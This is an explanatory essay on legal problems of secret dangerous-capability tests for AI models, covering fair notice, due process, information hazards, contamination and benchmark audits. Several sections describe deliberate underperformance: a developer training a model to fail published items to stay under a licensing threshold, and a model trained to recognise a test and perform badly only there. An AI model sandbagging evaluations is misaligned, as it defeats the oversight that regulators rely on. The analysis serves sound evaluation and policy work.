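# Secret AI Capability Tests and the Right to Know and Contest a Legal Standard

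## What is the conflict between secret AI tests and knowable law?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the controls of a power grid. AI companies and governments run these tests on new models and often keep the contents secret, because publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge or make the results unreliable. This secrecy causes little legal trouble when a score only informs someone's judgement, but when a law attaches a duty or a ban to the score, a company may have to obey a standard that it cannot read.

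In a hypothetical case, a statute requires developers to obtain a licence before releasing any AI model that scores above 60% on a government test of cyberattack skill. The test has 200 questions and tasks. A developer submits its new model, and the government agency that runs the test reports a score of 62%. The developer asks to see the questions, and the agency refuses.

Both the developer and the agency may have a point. A score of 62% means 124 correct answers out of 200, and the statute allows up to 120 without a licence. If the agency's answer key wrongly credited the model on four tasks, the true score is 60% and the developer needs no licence, but the developer has no way to find those four tasks. The agency, however, may hold working attack exercises that it would be reckless to circulate.

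### How a score becomes a legal trigger

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual testing process in four steps. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which are safer or smaller tasks that stand in for the harmful one. They try to get the model to do those tasks. If it succeeds, that triggers an action, such as a decision not to release the model until the developer has dealt with the risk. In the invented case, the evaluators might ask the model to find a planted flaw in a practice system, rather than attack a real power grid, and count how often it succeeds.

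A company that writes the fourth step into its own safety policy can later revise it. A statute turns the same step into a legal trigger, meaning a fact, such as a test score above a set level, that brings a legal duty or restriction into force. The threshold is the score or capability level at which the trigger operates, here 60%. Thresholds are common in law. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains, they let a government put heavier obligations on some companies without putting them on all.

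The 60% statute is fictional, and existing AI laws mostly use a different kind of trigger. Every regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares ties its obligations to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk and carries additional duties. A compute trigger creates hardly any secrecy problem because the threshold is public and the developer can count its own operations before and during training.

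A compute limit is a crude measure of danger, though. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy points out that a developer can arrange its training to stay under the limit, that better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, and that cheap adjustments after training can change what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a small model with unusual training data could also be dangerous in one field while doing poorly on general benchmarks. These are good reasons for a trigger that measures the dangerous capability itself.

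A system's capabilities are much harder for its developer to determine than the compute used to train it. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. To comply with a capability-based law, a developer therefore needs some access to the test or a good imitation of it, not just the number in the statute.

A law can also describe a capability without saying how to measure it. If a legislature writes only "models that can substantially assist a serious cyberattack", somebody still has to choose the tasks, the scoring and the cut-off. AI companies have had trouble doing this even for their own voluntary policies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), only one company's framework at that time, xAI's, named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and xAI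 had not yet decided which scores would trigger a response. If an agency makes these choices in secret, it decides much of what the law means.

### What is secret, and from whom

The phrase "secret test" covers too many situations to be much use in an argument. At least six things can be secret:

- the legal duty (no release without a licence)
- the capability it concerns (skill at cyberattack)
- the threshold (60%)
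- the test method, meaning the kinds of task, the tools and number of attempts that the model gets, and the scoring rules
- the test items, meaning the individual questions or tasks with their answer keys
- the result (62%), together with the agency's reasons for its finding

Who lacks the information matters just as much. In *Deep Secrecy*, a study of government secrets, Pozen (2010) argues that secrets differ in how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know, and when they find out. For a test with legal force, four audiences matter most: the developer, the developer's lawyers and outside experts, a court, and the public. Combining the six layers with these four audiences gives 24 possible secrets, which differ considerably in the harm they cause.

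| If this is secret | Developer | Its lawyers and experts | Court | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | May break a rule that it had no way to find | Have no text to interpret | Cannot tell whether the agency obeyed the law | Lives under rules that it cannot read |
| Capability | Does not know which skill to measure or limit | Cannot say what kind of model the law covers | Cannot judge whether the test fits the statute | Does not know which danger the law addresses |
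| Threshold | Cannot tell whether 62% is lawful | Cannot advise on whether to seek a licence | Cannot confirm that the score is over the limit | Cannot argue that the limit is too strict or too lax |
| Test method | Cannot build a comparable test of its own | Cannot look for flaws in the scoring | Must trust the agency that the score measures the skill | Cannot compare the test with others |
| Test items | Cannot find a wrong answer key, but cannot train on the answers either | Cannot check the four doubtful marks | Cannot settle a dispute about a particular task | Loses a chance for outside scientists to spot errors |
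| Result and reasons | Does not know what it has to answer | Have little to build an appeal on | Has no reasoning to review | Cannot see how the agency uses its power |

A newspaper could describe two different versions of the invented case in the same words. In the first, the agency publishes the duty, the capability, the 60% threshold and an account of the method, and withholds only the 200 test items from the public. The developer can still plan, because it can build a practice test from the published description, estimate its model's score, and then apply for a licence early or reduce the model's attack skills. The public can't see the items, which few people could assess and some could misuse. Withholding them weakens quality control, since independent scientists often find mistakes that a test's makers have missed, but the rule that developers must obey is still public.

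In the other version, the agency publishes all 200 items but withholds the threshold from the developer. The developer can calculate its exact score but still not know whether it may release the model. This makes the law less knowable than in the first version, so hiding the items from the public is less objectionable than hiding the threshold from the developer.

De Mooy proposes such a division, in which officials would publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep their detailed testing benchmarks classified. She wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Publishing a capability threshold would not quite achieve that because, as Barnett and Thiergart explain, a developer may know the limit but misjudge its model. De Mooy also suggests a public screen based on compute or some simpler measure of capability, which would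 make review easier to predict than the threshold alone would.

The hardest case in the table is the one where the items are secret from the developer. Before the test, this secrecy helps make the score useful. A developer that had the items could train its model to fail them, which would make the score too low. The items could also get into the training data by accident and make the score too high, a problem called contamination. After the test, the developer needs the items to challenge the four doubtful marks, and the same secrecy prevents it from doing so. The timing of disclosure, which Pozen asks about, therefore matters as much here as its content.

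Pozen imagines a secret intelligence plot and argues that telling just a few government lawyers could change what happens to it, because they bring different duties and habits of mind. An expert from outside the agency, bound to confidentiality, might do something similar for the 200 tasks. The expert could check the four marks, and the tasks would remain unknown to almost everyone else.

Real arrangements can fall into more than one cell. Executive Order 14409, a US presidential order that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the benchmarks and the threshold were classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework even though it was unclassified. Access may also differ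 within a single audience. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that participating companies will learn how their own models score, but suspects that developers without a security clearance may not. A company could hold a result that many of its own engineers are not allowed to see.

### Not knowing the rule, and not being able to answer the finding

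A developer that meets a secret test can make two legal complaints, and they need different remedies.

One objection to a secret test is that the developer could not know the standard beforehand. Under the legal principle of fair notice, the state may penalise a party only for breaking a rule that the party could have known and understood in advance. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), after the Commission had changed its policy on swearing on television. Under the Commission's 2001 guidance, the fact that a swear word was used only in passing weighed against a finding of indecency. In 2004 the Commission decided that a single swear word could break the law, and it then found violations in broadcasts from 2002 and 2003. The Court set aside the Commission's orders because the broadcasters had no notice of the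 new policy when the programmes aired.

The Court explained in *Fox* that a rule is vague when nobody can tell which fact the government has to prove. Occasional difficulty in proving that fact does not by itself make the rule vague. In the invented 60% case, if the agency publishes the capability, method and threshold, the fact is reasonably clear: this model scores above 60% on a test of this skill, run in this way. Keeping the test items secret makes that fact hard to dispute, which is a serious problem but not one of vagueness. If the threshold is secret, the developer does not know what the fact is. Publishing only "60%" would not be enough either, because the developer would not know which skill the test measures. The analogy is limited because *Fox* concerned a regulator's change of interpretation in a case about speech, not a confidential measurement.

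The other complaint is that the developer cannot answer the finding afterwards. This is a matter of procedural due process, the right to notice and a chance to answer before the state takes away a protected interest. In an essay in *Getting to the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron says government should impose a "penalty, stigma, or serious loss" on a person only through proper procedures, including a hearing. Both complaints involve notice, but fair notice means the developer can learn the rule before it acts, while notice in procedural due process means it learns what the agency has found and why, in time to respond.

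Legal philosophers draw a similar distinction when they discuss the rule of law. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), formal principles require norms to be general, clear, public, stable and laid down in advance, while procedural principles concern how institutions administer those norms. People need public norms partly so that they can plan around them. For example, a developer could use this knowledge when deciding whether to pay for a large training run.

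A government can satisfy either demand and fail the other. If the agency kept the threshold secret until it sent the letter and then opened all its files, the developer could contest every mark. But it would already have spent a year building a product without knowing that 60% was the limit, and more disclosure at the hearing would not fix that. If the statute instead stated the 60% limit and the letter gave only the score, the developer would know the rule from the start. However clear the statute was, though, the developer could not show that the agency had applied it wrongly.

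### The public's own interest

The public's interest is in open government. It shares neither complaint, because it has no model to release and no finding to answer. Pozen notes that all citizens of a democracy may claim access to a state secret, even one that directly concerns only a few people, because the government acts in their name and must account to them. He does not conclude that every secret is illegitimate, and he worries much more about deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect, than about shallow ones, where people know that the government is withholding something and can at least demand it. The items in the 60% case are a shallow secret.

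This interest can remain after the developer's own complaints are resolved. The agency might show the developer everything in confidence, correct the four marks and withdraw its demand for a licence. Other people would still not know whether the agency treats competing companies alike, or whether 60% is a sensible limit. The two interests can also conflict. For example, a company whose model has just scored 62% on a cyberattack test may be happy for the result to stay private.

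Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that does not develop AI, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework under Executive Order 14409, not to contest a score. Joe Allen (2026) announced the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

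Satisfying the public's interest may take less disclosure than a developer needs for an appeal. De Mooy asks for yearly unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviews, how long the reviews take and how they end. De Mooy also asks for summary reports to Congress and for prompt public notice, with a stated basis, whenever a review leads to a restriction. An agency could supply all of this without releasing any test items.

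## Why are tests of dangerous capabilities kept secret?

Testers have three main reasons for keeping a dangerous-capability test secret. Its contents could help an attacker, they could leak into the data that developers use to train models, or a developer that wants a low score could use them to train its model to fail. These reasons concern different audiences, though people often treat them as a single argument for secrecy. A question that is too dangerous to publish may be safe to share with a developer's own biologists. An agency may still have to withhold even a harmless question from the developer so that the developer can't train its model to fail it. Most leading AI companies now run proprietary biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse the right biology questions.

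### Information that could help an attacker

A test of weapons skill can create an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A question may describe an obstacle that its expert author met in the laboratory, so an attacker could learn from a collection of such questions where the difficult steps are. The answer key gives a specialist-checked way past each obstacle. A grading guide lists what a good answer must contain, which would help an attacker judge whether an AI model's advice is sound. If a computer program does the grading, the attacker could use it to train a freely downloadable model, by rewarding the model for every answer the program accepts.

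Running these tests produces additional dangerous material, because a capable model gives good answers. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of how models respond to attempts to extract dangerous biomedical advice, therefore does not publicly release the full text of the most harmful responses or the riskiest prompts.

Even a score alone can help an attacker. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three laboratory-related tasks. One task was to design DNA orders that would evade manufacturers' screening for dangerous sequences. Three models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, while the other four had average scores between 39% and 78%, compared with 22% for human experts. An attacker could use those results to choose a model, but manufacturers and AI companies can also use them to judge how urgently they need better defences. Liu and colleagues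 published the scores and grading criteria but withheld the prompt for the screening task. They acknowledge an "attention hazard", the risk of drawing people towards a dangerous method even when its details are already public, but judge that the benefits to safety testing outweigh it.

Two biology tests handle the same hazard differently. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test intended for anyone to use. The first version of WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions ask for knowledge that comes before, is close to, or forms one part of the dangerous knowledge. For example, knowing how one component of a cyberweapon works stands in for being able to build the whole weapon.

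At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. Specialists then flagged anything they considered sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive and published the rest. It also restricted access to the collection of biology papers that accompanies the test. Researchers who want the papers must fill in a form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, and agree not to pass them on.

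Safer questions can be published, but they measure the danger only indirectly. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. A legal threshold based on WMDP scores could therefore restrict models that are not dangerous.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, took the other course with its Virology Capabilities Test. The test describes practical laboratory problems and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed and edited these without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions,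 221 of them with images. SecureBio also excluded a small part of virology because it judged the material too hazardous.

Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The best model in SecureBio's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, ahead of every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio restricts access to the questions but publishes the scores on its dashboard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the work, says in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

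The information hazard can justify keeping items, answer keys, grading guides and some model responses from the public. Occasionally it also justifies delaying a result. The Forum is helping to fund a study of whether an AI model helps novices carry out a laboratory procedure, and a board of biosafety and national security experts will review the findings before publication. But the hazard is no reason to hide a legal duty, and little reason to hide a threshold, because knowing that a threshold is 60% doesn't help anyone attack a power grid. It's also a weaker reason for withholding the material from a few vetted specialists at the developer, because the developer already controls a model that can produce many of the answers.

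How long a test remains hazardous to publish depends on its subject. CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, used a public cyberattack test called ExploitBench in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the test, models try to build attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and they receive the repair for each flaw. An attack on a repaired flaw becomes less useful as people update their browsers. The human body has no comparable update, and a technique for growing a virus may work for decades. An agency could perhaps publish old cyber tasks after a year or two, but some biology questions may never be safe to release.

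### Questions that leak into training data

Contamination can happen by accident. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. If a test's makers post their questions on a code-sharing site, a developer's software may collect them. Questions also reach the web when researchers quote them in papers, users discuss them in forums, or people publish transcripts of models answering them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a score can be too high even when test items only resemble the training data.

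One defence is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that the makers put into every file containing test items. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. An outsider can also give a finished model the first half of the string and see whether it supplies the rest, which would suggest that the model trained on at least one of the files. But someone who copies a question into a forum will usually leave out the string, and the makers can't force a developer to search for it. A developer that wants to train on the test items can also use the string to find them.

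A held-out set works better against an uncooperative developer. The test's makers publish only some of their questions and keep the rest private. If a model does much better on the published questions, it was probably trained on them, provided the two sets closely match in kind and difficulty. Otherwise, the gap may come from differences between the questions.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows why this is difficult in practice. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of two leading American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real faults in well-known software, and on PortBench, a private test CAISI wrote in which models rewrite programs from one programming language into another.

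| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 points |

GLM-5.2 was less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but more than 36 points behind on the private one, PortBench. CAISI called PortBench "uncontaminated" and used it to question Z.ai's claim, noting that even the older Claude Opus 4.6 had done significantly better than GLM-5.2 on it.

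Repairing a fault and translating a whole program are different skills, and the tests count success differently, so the 33.6-point difference can't be taken as the amount of contamination. Claude Opus 4.8 also fell, by 26 points, and the table doesn't show whether it too had seen many of the public problems or PortBench is harder for some models than for others. CAISI did establish that a developer's good results on public tests may not carry over to tasks the developer has not seen. An agency that relied only on public tests would have missed this.

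Private questions also need protection during the test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the questions never passed through Z.ai's systems. It used cloud services to test the OpenAI and Anthropic models because those models cannot be downloaded. A tester who relies on cloud services may need assurances that the developer will not record and reuse the questions.

Contamination justifies hiding only a small part of the law, namely the test items, their answer keys and close paraphrases, and only where these might reach training data. Publishing a threshold doesn't contaminate anything, and neither does letting a lawyer read a question in a locked room, provided that the question stays there. Once a model has been trained and scored, showing the developer the items can't change that score. Disclosure could still affect the next model's score, so the agency has reason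 to keep the items secret for as long as it plans to reuse them.

### When a developer wants a low score

Like exam candidates, AI companies usually want high scores, in their case because high scores attract customers. The incentive reverses when a high score triggers a law. Under the invented 60% statute, a developer benefits from a low score and may be able to get one deliberately.

Suppose that a test has 100 items and the agency has published 40 of them. A model correctly answers 28 of the published items and 42 of the private ones, 70% of each, so it scores 70%. The developer then trains it to fail all 40 published items. The model still gets 42 private items right, so its score falls to 42%, well below the threshold, although its ability on the private items is unchanged. If the published items had instead leaked into the training data by accident and the model had memorised every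 answer, its score would have risen to 82%.

| What happened in training | Published items correct (of 40) | Private items correct (of 60) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw no test items | 28 | 42 | 70% |
| It memorised the published answers | 40 | 42 | 82% |
| The developer trained it to fail every published item | 0 | 42 | 42% |
| The developer trained it to fail just enough of them | 18 | 42 | 60% |

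An agency that counted only the private items would record a score of 70% in every row. If it counts all 100, it should at least compare the two groups, because a model that fails every published item and passes 70% of the private ones looks suspicious. A more careful developer would choose the last row, where the model loses just ten marks, because the statute requires a licence only above 60%. The model would then pass 45% of the published items and 70% of the private ones. If the items are equally difficult, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 80 tests, which is a good reason to investigate but not proof of cheating.

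A developer can also lower a score legitimately, by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, and a licensing law ought to reward this. Li and colleagues tested a method for this called unlearning. They trained models on biology papers and computer code about the dangerous subjects, but not on the WMDP questions. The training pushed the models' internal activity on this material towards that of a novice while keeping it the same on ordinary text. One model's biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

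They then tested their models on the 122 sensitive questions they had held back. Both before and after the training, the models scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions. A regulator would hope to see this result after an honest attempt to remove a capability. It differs from the last two rows of the table, where scores fall only on the published questions. The private questions therefore counted as evidence in the developer's favour. The method was still imprecise, since the models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

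Keeping test questions private won't expose every misleading low score, because a model may refuse to answer questions on a whole subject, including ones it has never seen. In its April 2026 tests, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with earlier models on a set of questions about especially dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of them and GPT-5.4 had refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they did answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then supplied part of the solution anyway. This can happen without anyone gaming the test, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. But an agency that marks each refusal as a failure will underestimate what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards. More secrecy would not help with this problem. To reduce it, CAISI ran its capability tests on versions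 of the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

Some testers want to hide the method too. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* that it keeps details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". This concern has some merit, because a developer that knew the exact wording of the instructions and the layout of the practice computer network could train its model to recognise the test and perform badly only there. A general account of the kinds of task, the tools available, the number of attempts and the scoring rule would be little help in doing this, and the developer needs that account to build its own practice test. CAISI's published description of PortBench gives the task and the scoring rule in a few sentences without revealing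 any programs.

Gaming is a reason to keep the test items secret, but not the threshold. The careful developer in the last row needed to know both the 60% limit and the 40 published items. Without the items, a developer can still lower the score by making the model worse at cyberattack, which the law is meant to encourage, or by making it hide its ability across the whole subject. A secret threshold would not prevent that hiding, since the developer could aim for as low a score as possible, but it would leave an honest developer unable to tell whether it needs a licence.

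Unlike concern about an information hazard, this concern about gaming applies mainly to the developer. It lasts until the agency stops using the items, which may be soon. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in 2026 that models were mastering public cyber tests faster than researchers could replace them. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents, with extra training and help from human experts, had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Once a test is too easy to tell strong models apart, the agency has little reason to protect its scores from gaming, though some of the contents may still be hazardous.

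An agency could also release its test items earlier and write new ones. WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 4,157 questions, or roughly $50 each, so 200 new multiple-choice questions would cost about $10,000. Realistic attack exercises would cost far more, and few experts can write them. Still, replacing a few disputed items may cost little compared with wrongly delaying a model, and an agency should have to show otherwise before it cites the risk of gaming to justify permanent secrecy.

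### The case for publishing

Li and colleagues released WMDP partly because they thought private testing was holding back research. They argued that private tests covered a few narrow routes to harm and that outsiders could not use them to develop ways of making models safer. Their work on unlearning supports this argument, since other researchers can now try a different method on the same questions and compare the results. A secret test might have measured the danger more directly, but it would not have allowed that comparison.

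Open tests also let testers check each other. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 correctly. It also noticed that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' and suggested likely causes, such as different instructions and different limits on how much text a model may produce. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics problems, scores fell by 5 to 10%. If a test is secret and has only one official tester, a developer might never learn that a poor set-up had changed its model's score.

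Letting more people read a test also helps to find its mistakes. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers to its virology questions, and someone has to read the questions to find out whether the models or the experts are right. Restricted access allows some of this checking, but it leaves other readers unable to explain discrepancies between published accounts of a test. For example, SecureBio counts 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, 101 of them without images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, gives a total of 279, of which 107 need no image. The makers may have revised the test for good reasons, but a reader without the questions can't check how comparable scores from the two versions are.

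The public has its own reasons to want the results and the thresholds. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) criticizes companies for starting to set their thresholds for concern so high that a real virologist might not reach them. Outsiders could not make this important criticism without knowing both the companies' thresholds and how human experts perform. If only officials knew these numbers, the public would have to trust that they had noticed the problem.

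None of these arguments requires an agency to publish dangerous answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes sorting information from biology tests into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see, and what should stay private. A little more disclosure can help outsiders a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4. Readers could not tell from the company's description whether the questions asked for simple facts or something harder. Publishing one question, with any dangerous details removed, would have told them a good deal while keeping the other 32 private, though it would not have shown whether the answer key to those 32 was correct.

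## How can a hidden capability test go wrong?

Even tests that experts wrote and leading AI companies relied on can have wrong answer keys and faulty marking programs. In 2026, audits found serious errors in three such tests, two of programming and one of mathematics. None of the three is a classified test of weapons or cyberattack skill, so the audits don't establish an error rate for those tests. But they show what kinds of mistakes careful people overlook and what someone has to see to find them.

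### Faulty items and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified is a public test of 500 problems in which models repair real software faults. Each problem comes with checks, small programs that run on the model's code and decide whether the repair works. The model can't see the checks, and its repair must pass all of them. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each of which three software engineers reviewed to remove unfair problems.

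Many unfair problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the checks were too strict. One set of checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model could repair the fault properly and still fail. In another 26, the checks required extra work. One description covered a single repair, but its checks tested for three.

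The auditors started with problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty checks are more likely, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole test. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. OpenAI also found contamination, as every frontier model it probed could reproduce details of some problems, or their official fixes, from memory.

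OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken. Panels of five engineers found 249 broken. The engineers formed a view of each task from its description, checks and official solution before looking at how models had attempted it. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

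Some errors in SWE-Bench Pro made scores too high. If the checks cover only part of a task, an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken and a model fails fewer than 20%, then broken tasks that it passes must make up at least a tenth of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

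FrontierMath is more like a government's secret test, because nearly all of it is private. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems for the research organisation Epoch AI. Solving one can take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

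OpenAI had much better access to the test than other developers. It commissioned 300 of the questions, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owns them and has the statements and solutions for all but 50. A rival that lost marks because of a wrong answer key would have had only its score and the few published examples as evidence. Epoch AI eventually found the errors in its own test without a rival having to prove them. A government agency could check its own tests as thoroughly, which would make a right to contest less useful. But a developer whose model has just lost a licence has a stronger reason than the agency to look for errors.

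The FrontierMath corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts by the aggregator backlist. That's reassuring for anyone who uses the test to compare models, but not for a company facing a legal threshold. The threshold applies to the score itself, so a few points could change the outcome even if every model kept its rank.

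Most of the errors in these audits made models look less capable than they were. A developer hoping to stay under a licensing threshold would have no reason to report such errors, and the agency might let a dangerous model through. A developer's right to contest would therefore mainly expose errors that make a score too high, so someone else has to look for errors that make it too low.

### A score near the threshold

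Suppose the agency in the invented licensing case expands its test from 200 items to 400, and the marking program credits a new model with 248 correct answers, a score of 62%, which is two points over the limit. The agency lets the developer's experts read the items, and they find 30 faulty ones, 28 of which the program had wrongly credited to the model. Once the agency removes all 30, the score is 220 out of 370, or 59.5%, and the developer needs no licence.

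Here 7.5% of the items were faulty, a far smaller share than in the SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath audits, but the errors mostly worked in favor of giving the model credit. If the model had received credit on 19 of the 30 faulty items, about the same rate as on the rest of the test, removing all 30 would have left the score at 61.9%. For the score to fall to the limit, the model must have received credit on at least 26 of them.

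A lax marking program could produce errors as lopsided as that. So could a selective search, because the developer's experts have an incentive to examine the 248 items the model passed but not the 152 it failed. Suppose a neutral reviewer then finds 12 correct answers that the marking program had rejected. Crediting these raises the score to 62.7%, and the developer needs a licence after all.

| Correction | Right answers | Items | Score |
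|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 400 | 62.0% |
| Strike 30 faulty items, 19 of them credited to the model | 229 | 370 | 61.9% |
| Strike 30 faulty items, 28 of them credited to the model | 220 | 370 | 59.5% |
| Strike the same 30, then credit 12 correct answers that the program had rejected | 232 | 370 | 62.7% |

A fair check would cover every item or a random sample. The SWE-bench Verified audit started from a model's failures, so it had the opposite bias to the developer's experts.

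Even with a perfect answer key, the 62% score would be uncertain, because the 400 items are a sample of all the tasks that an attacker might attempt. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400), or about 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 67%. A model that could do exactly 60% of such tasks would score 62% or higher about one time in five.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what "score" means in the statute. *New Report*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the statute refers to these particular 400 items, 62% is over the limit and the interval from 57% to 67% is irrelevant, though a second run might give a slightly different score because models don't always answer a question the same way twice. If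 the statute refers to skill at cyberattack in general, 248 right answers are weak evidence that the model is over the limit. The words "scores above 60%" alone would leave this open, and the developer would need to know which reading the agency had used.

### Settings and scoring rules

The same model can get very different scores on the same items, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses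 the history when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law set a 60% threshold on this test, GPT-6 Astra would cross it only at maximum effort in the Standard harness, but at every setting with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize regards both results as valid, because the Standard harness allows like-for-like comparison between companies and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The Provider Adapter result seems more relevant to a dangerous-capability test, since an attacker will use whatever works best. A developer that wanted to avoid a licence would argue for the Standard result, but it could hardly argue at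 all if the agency sent it a score without the settings.

Test settings are easily overlooked, even when they are public. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to an earlier model's 7.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that they came from different harnesses.

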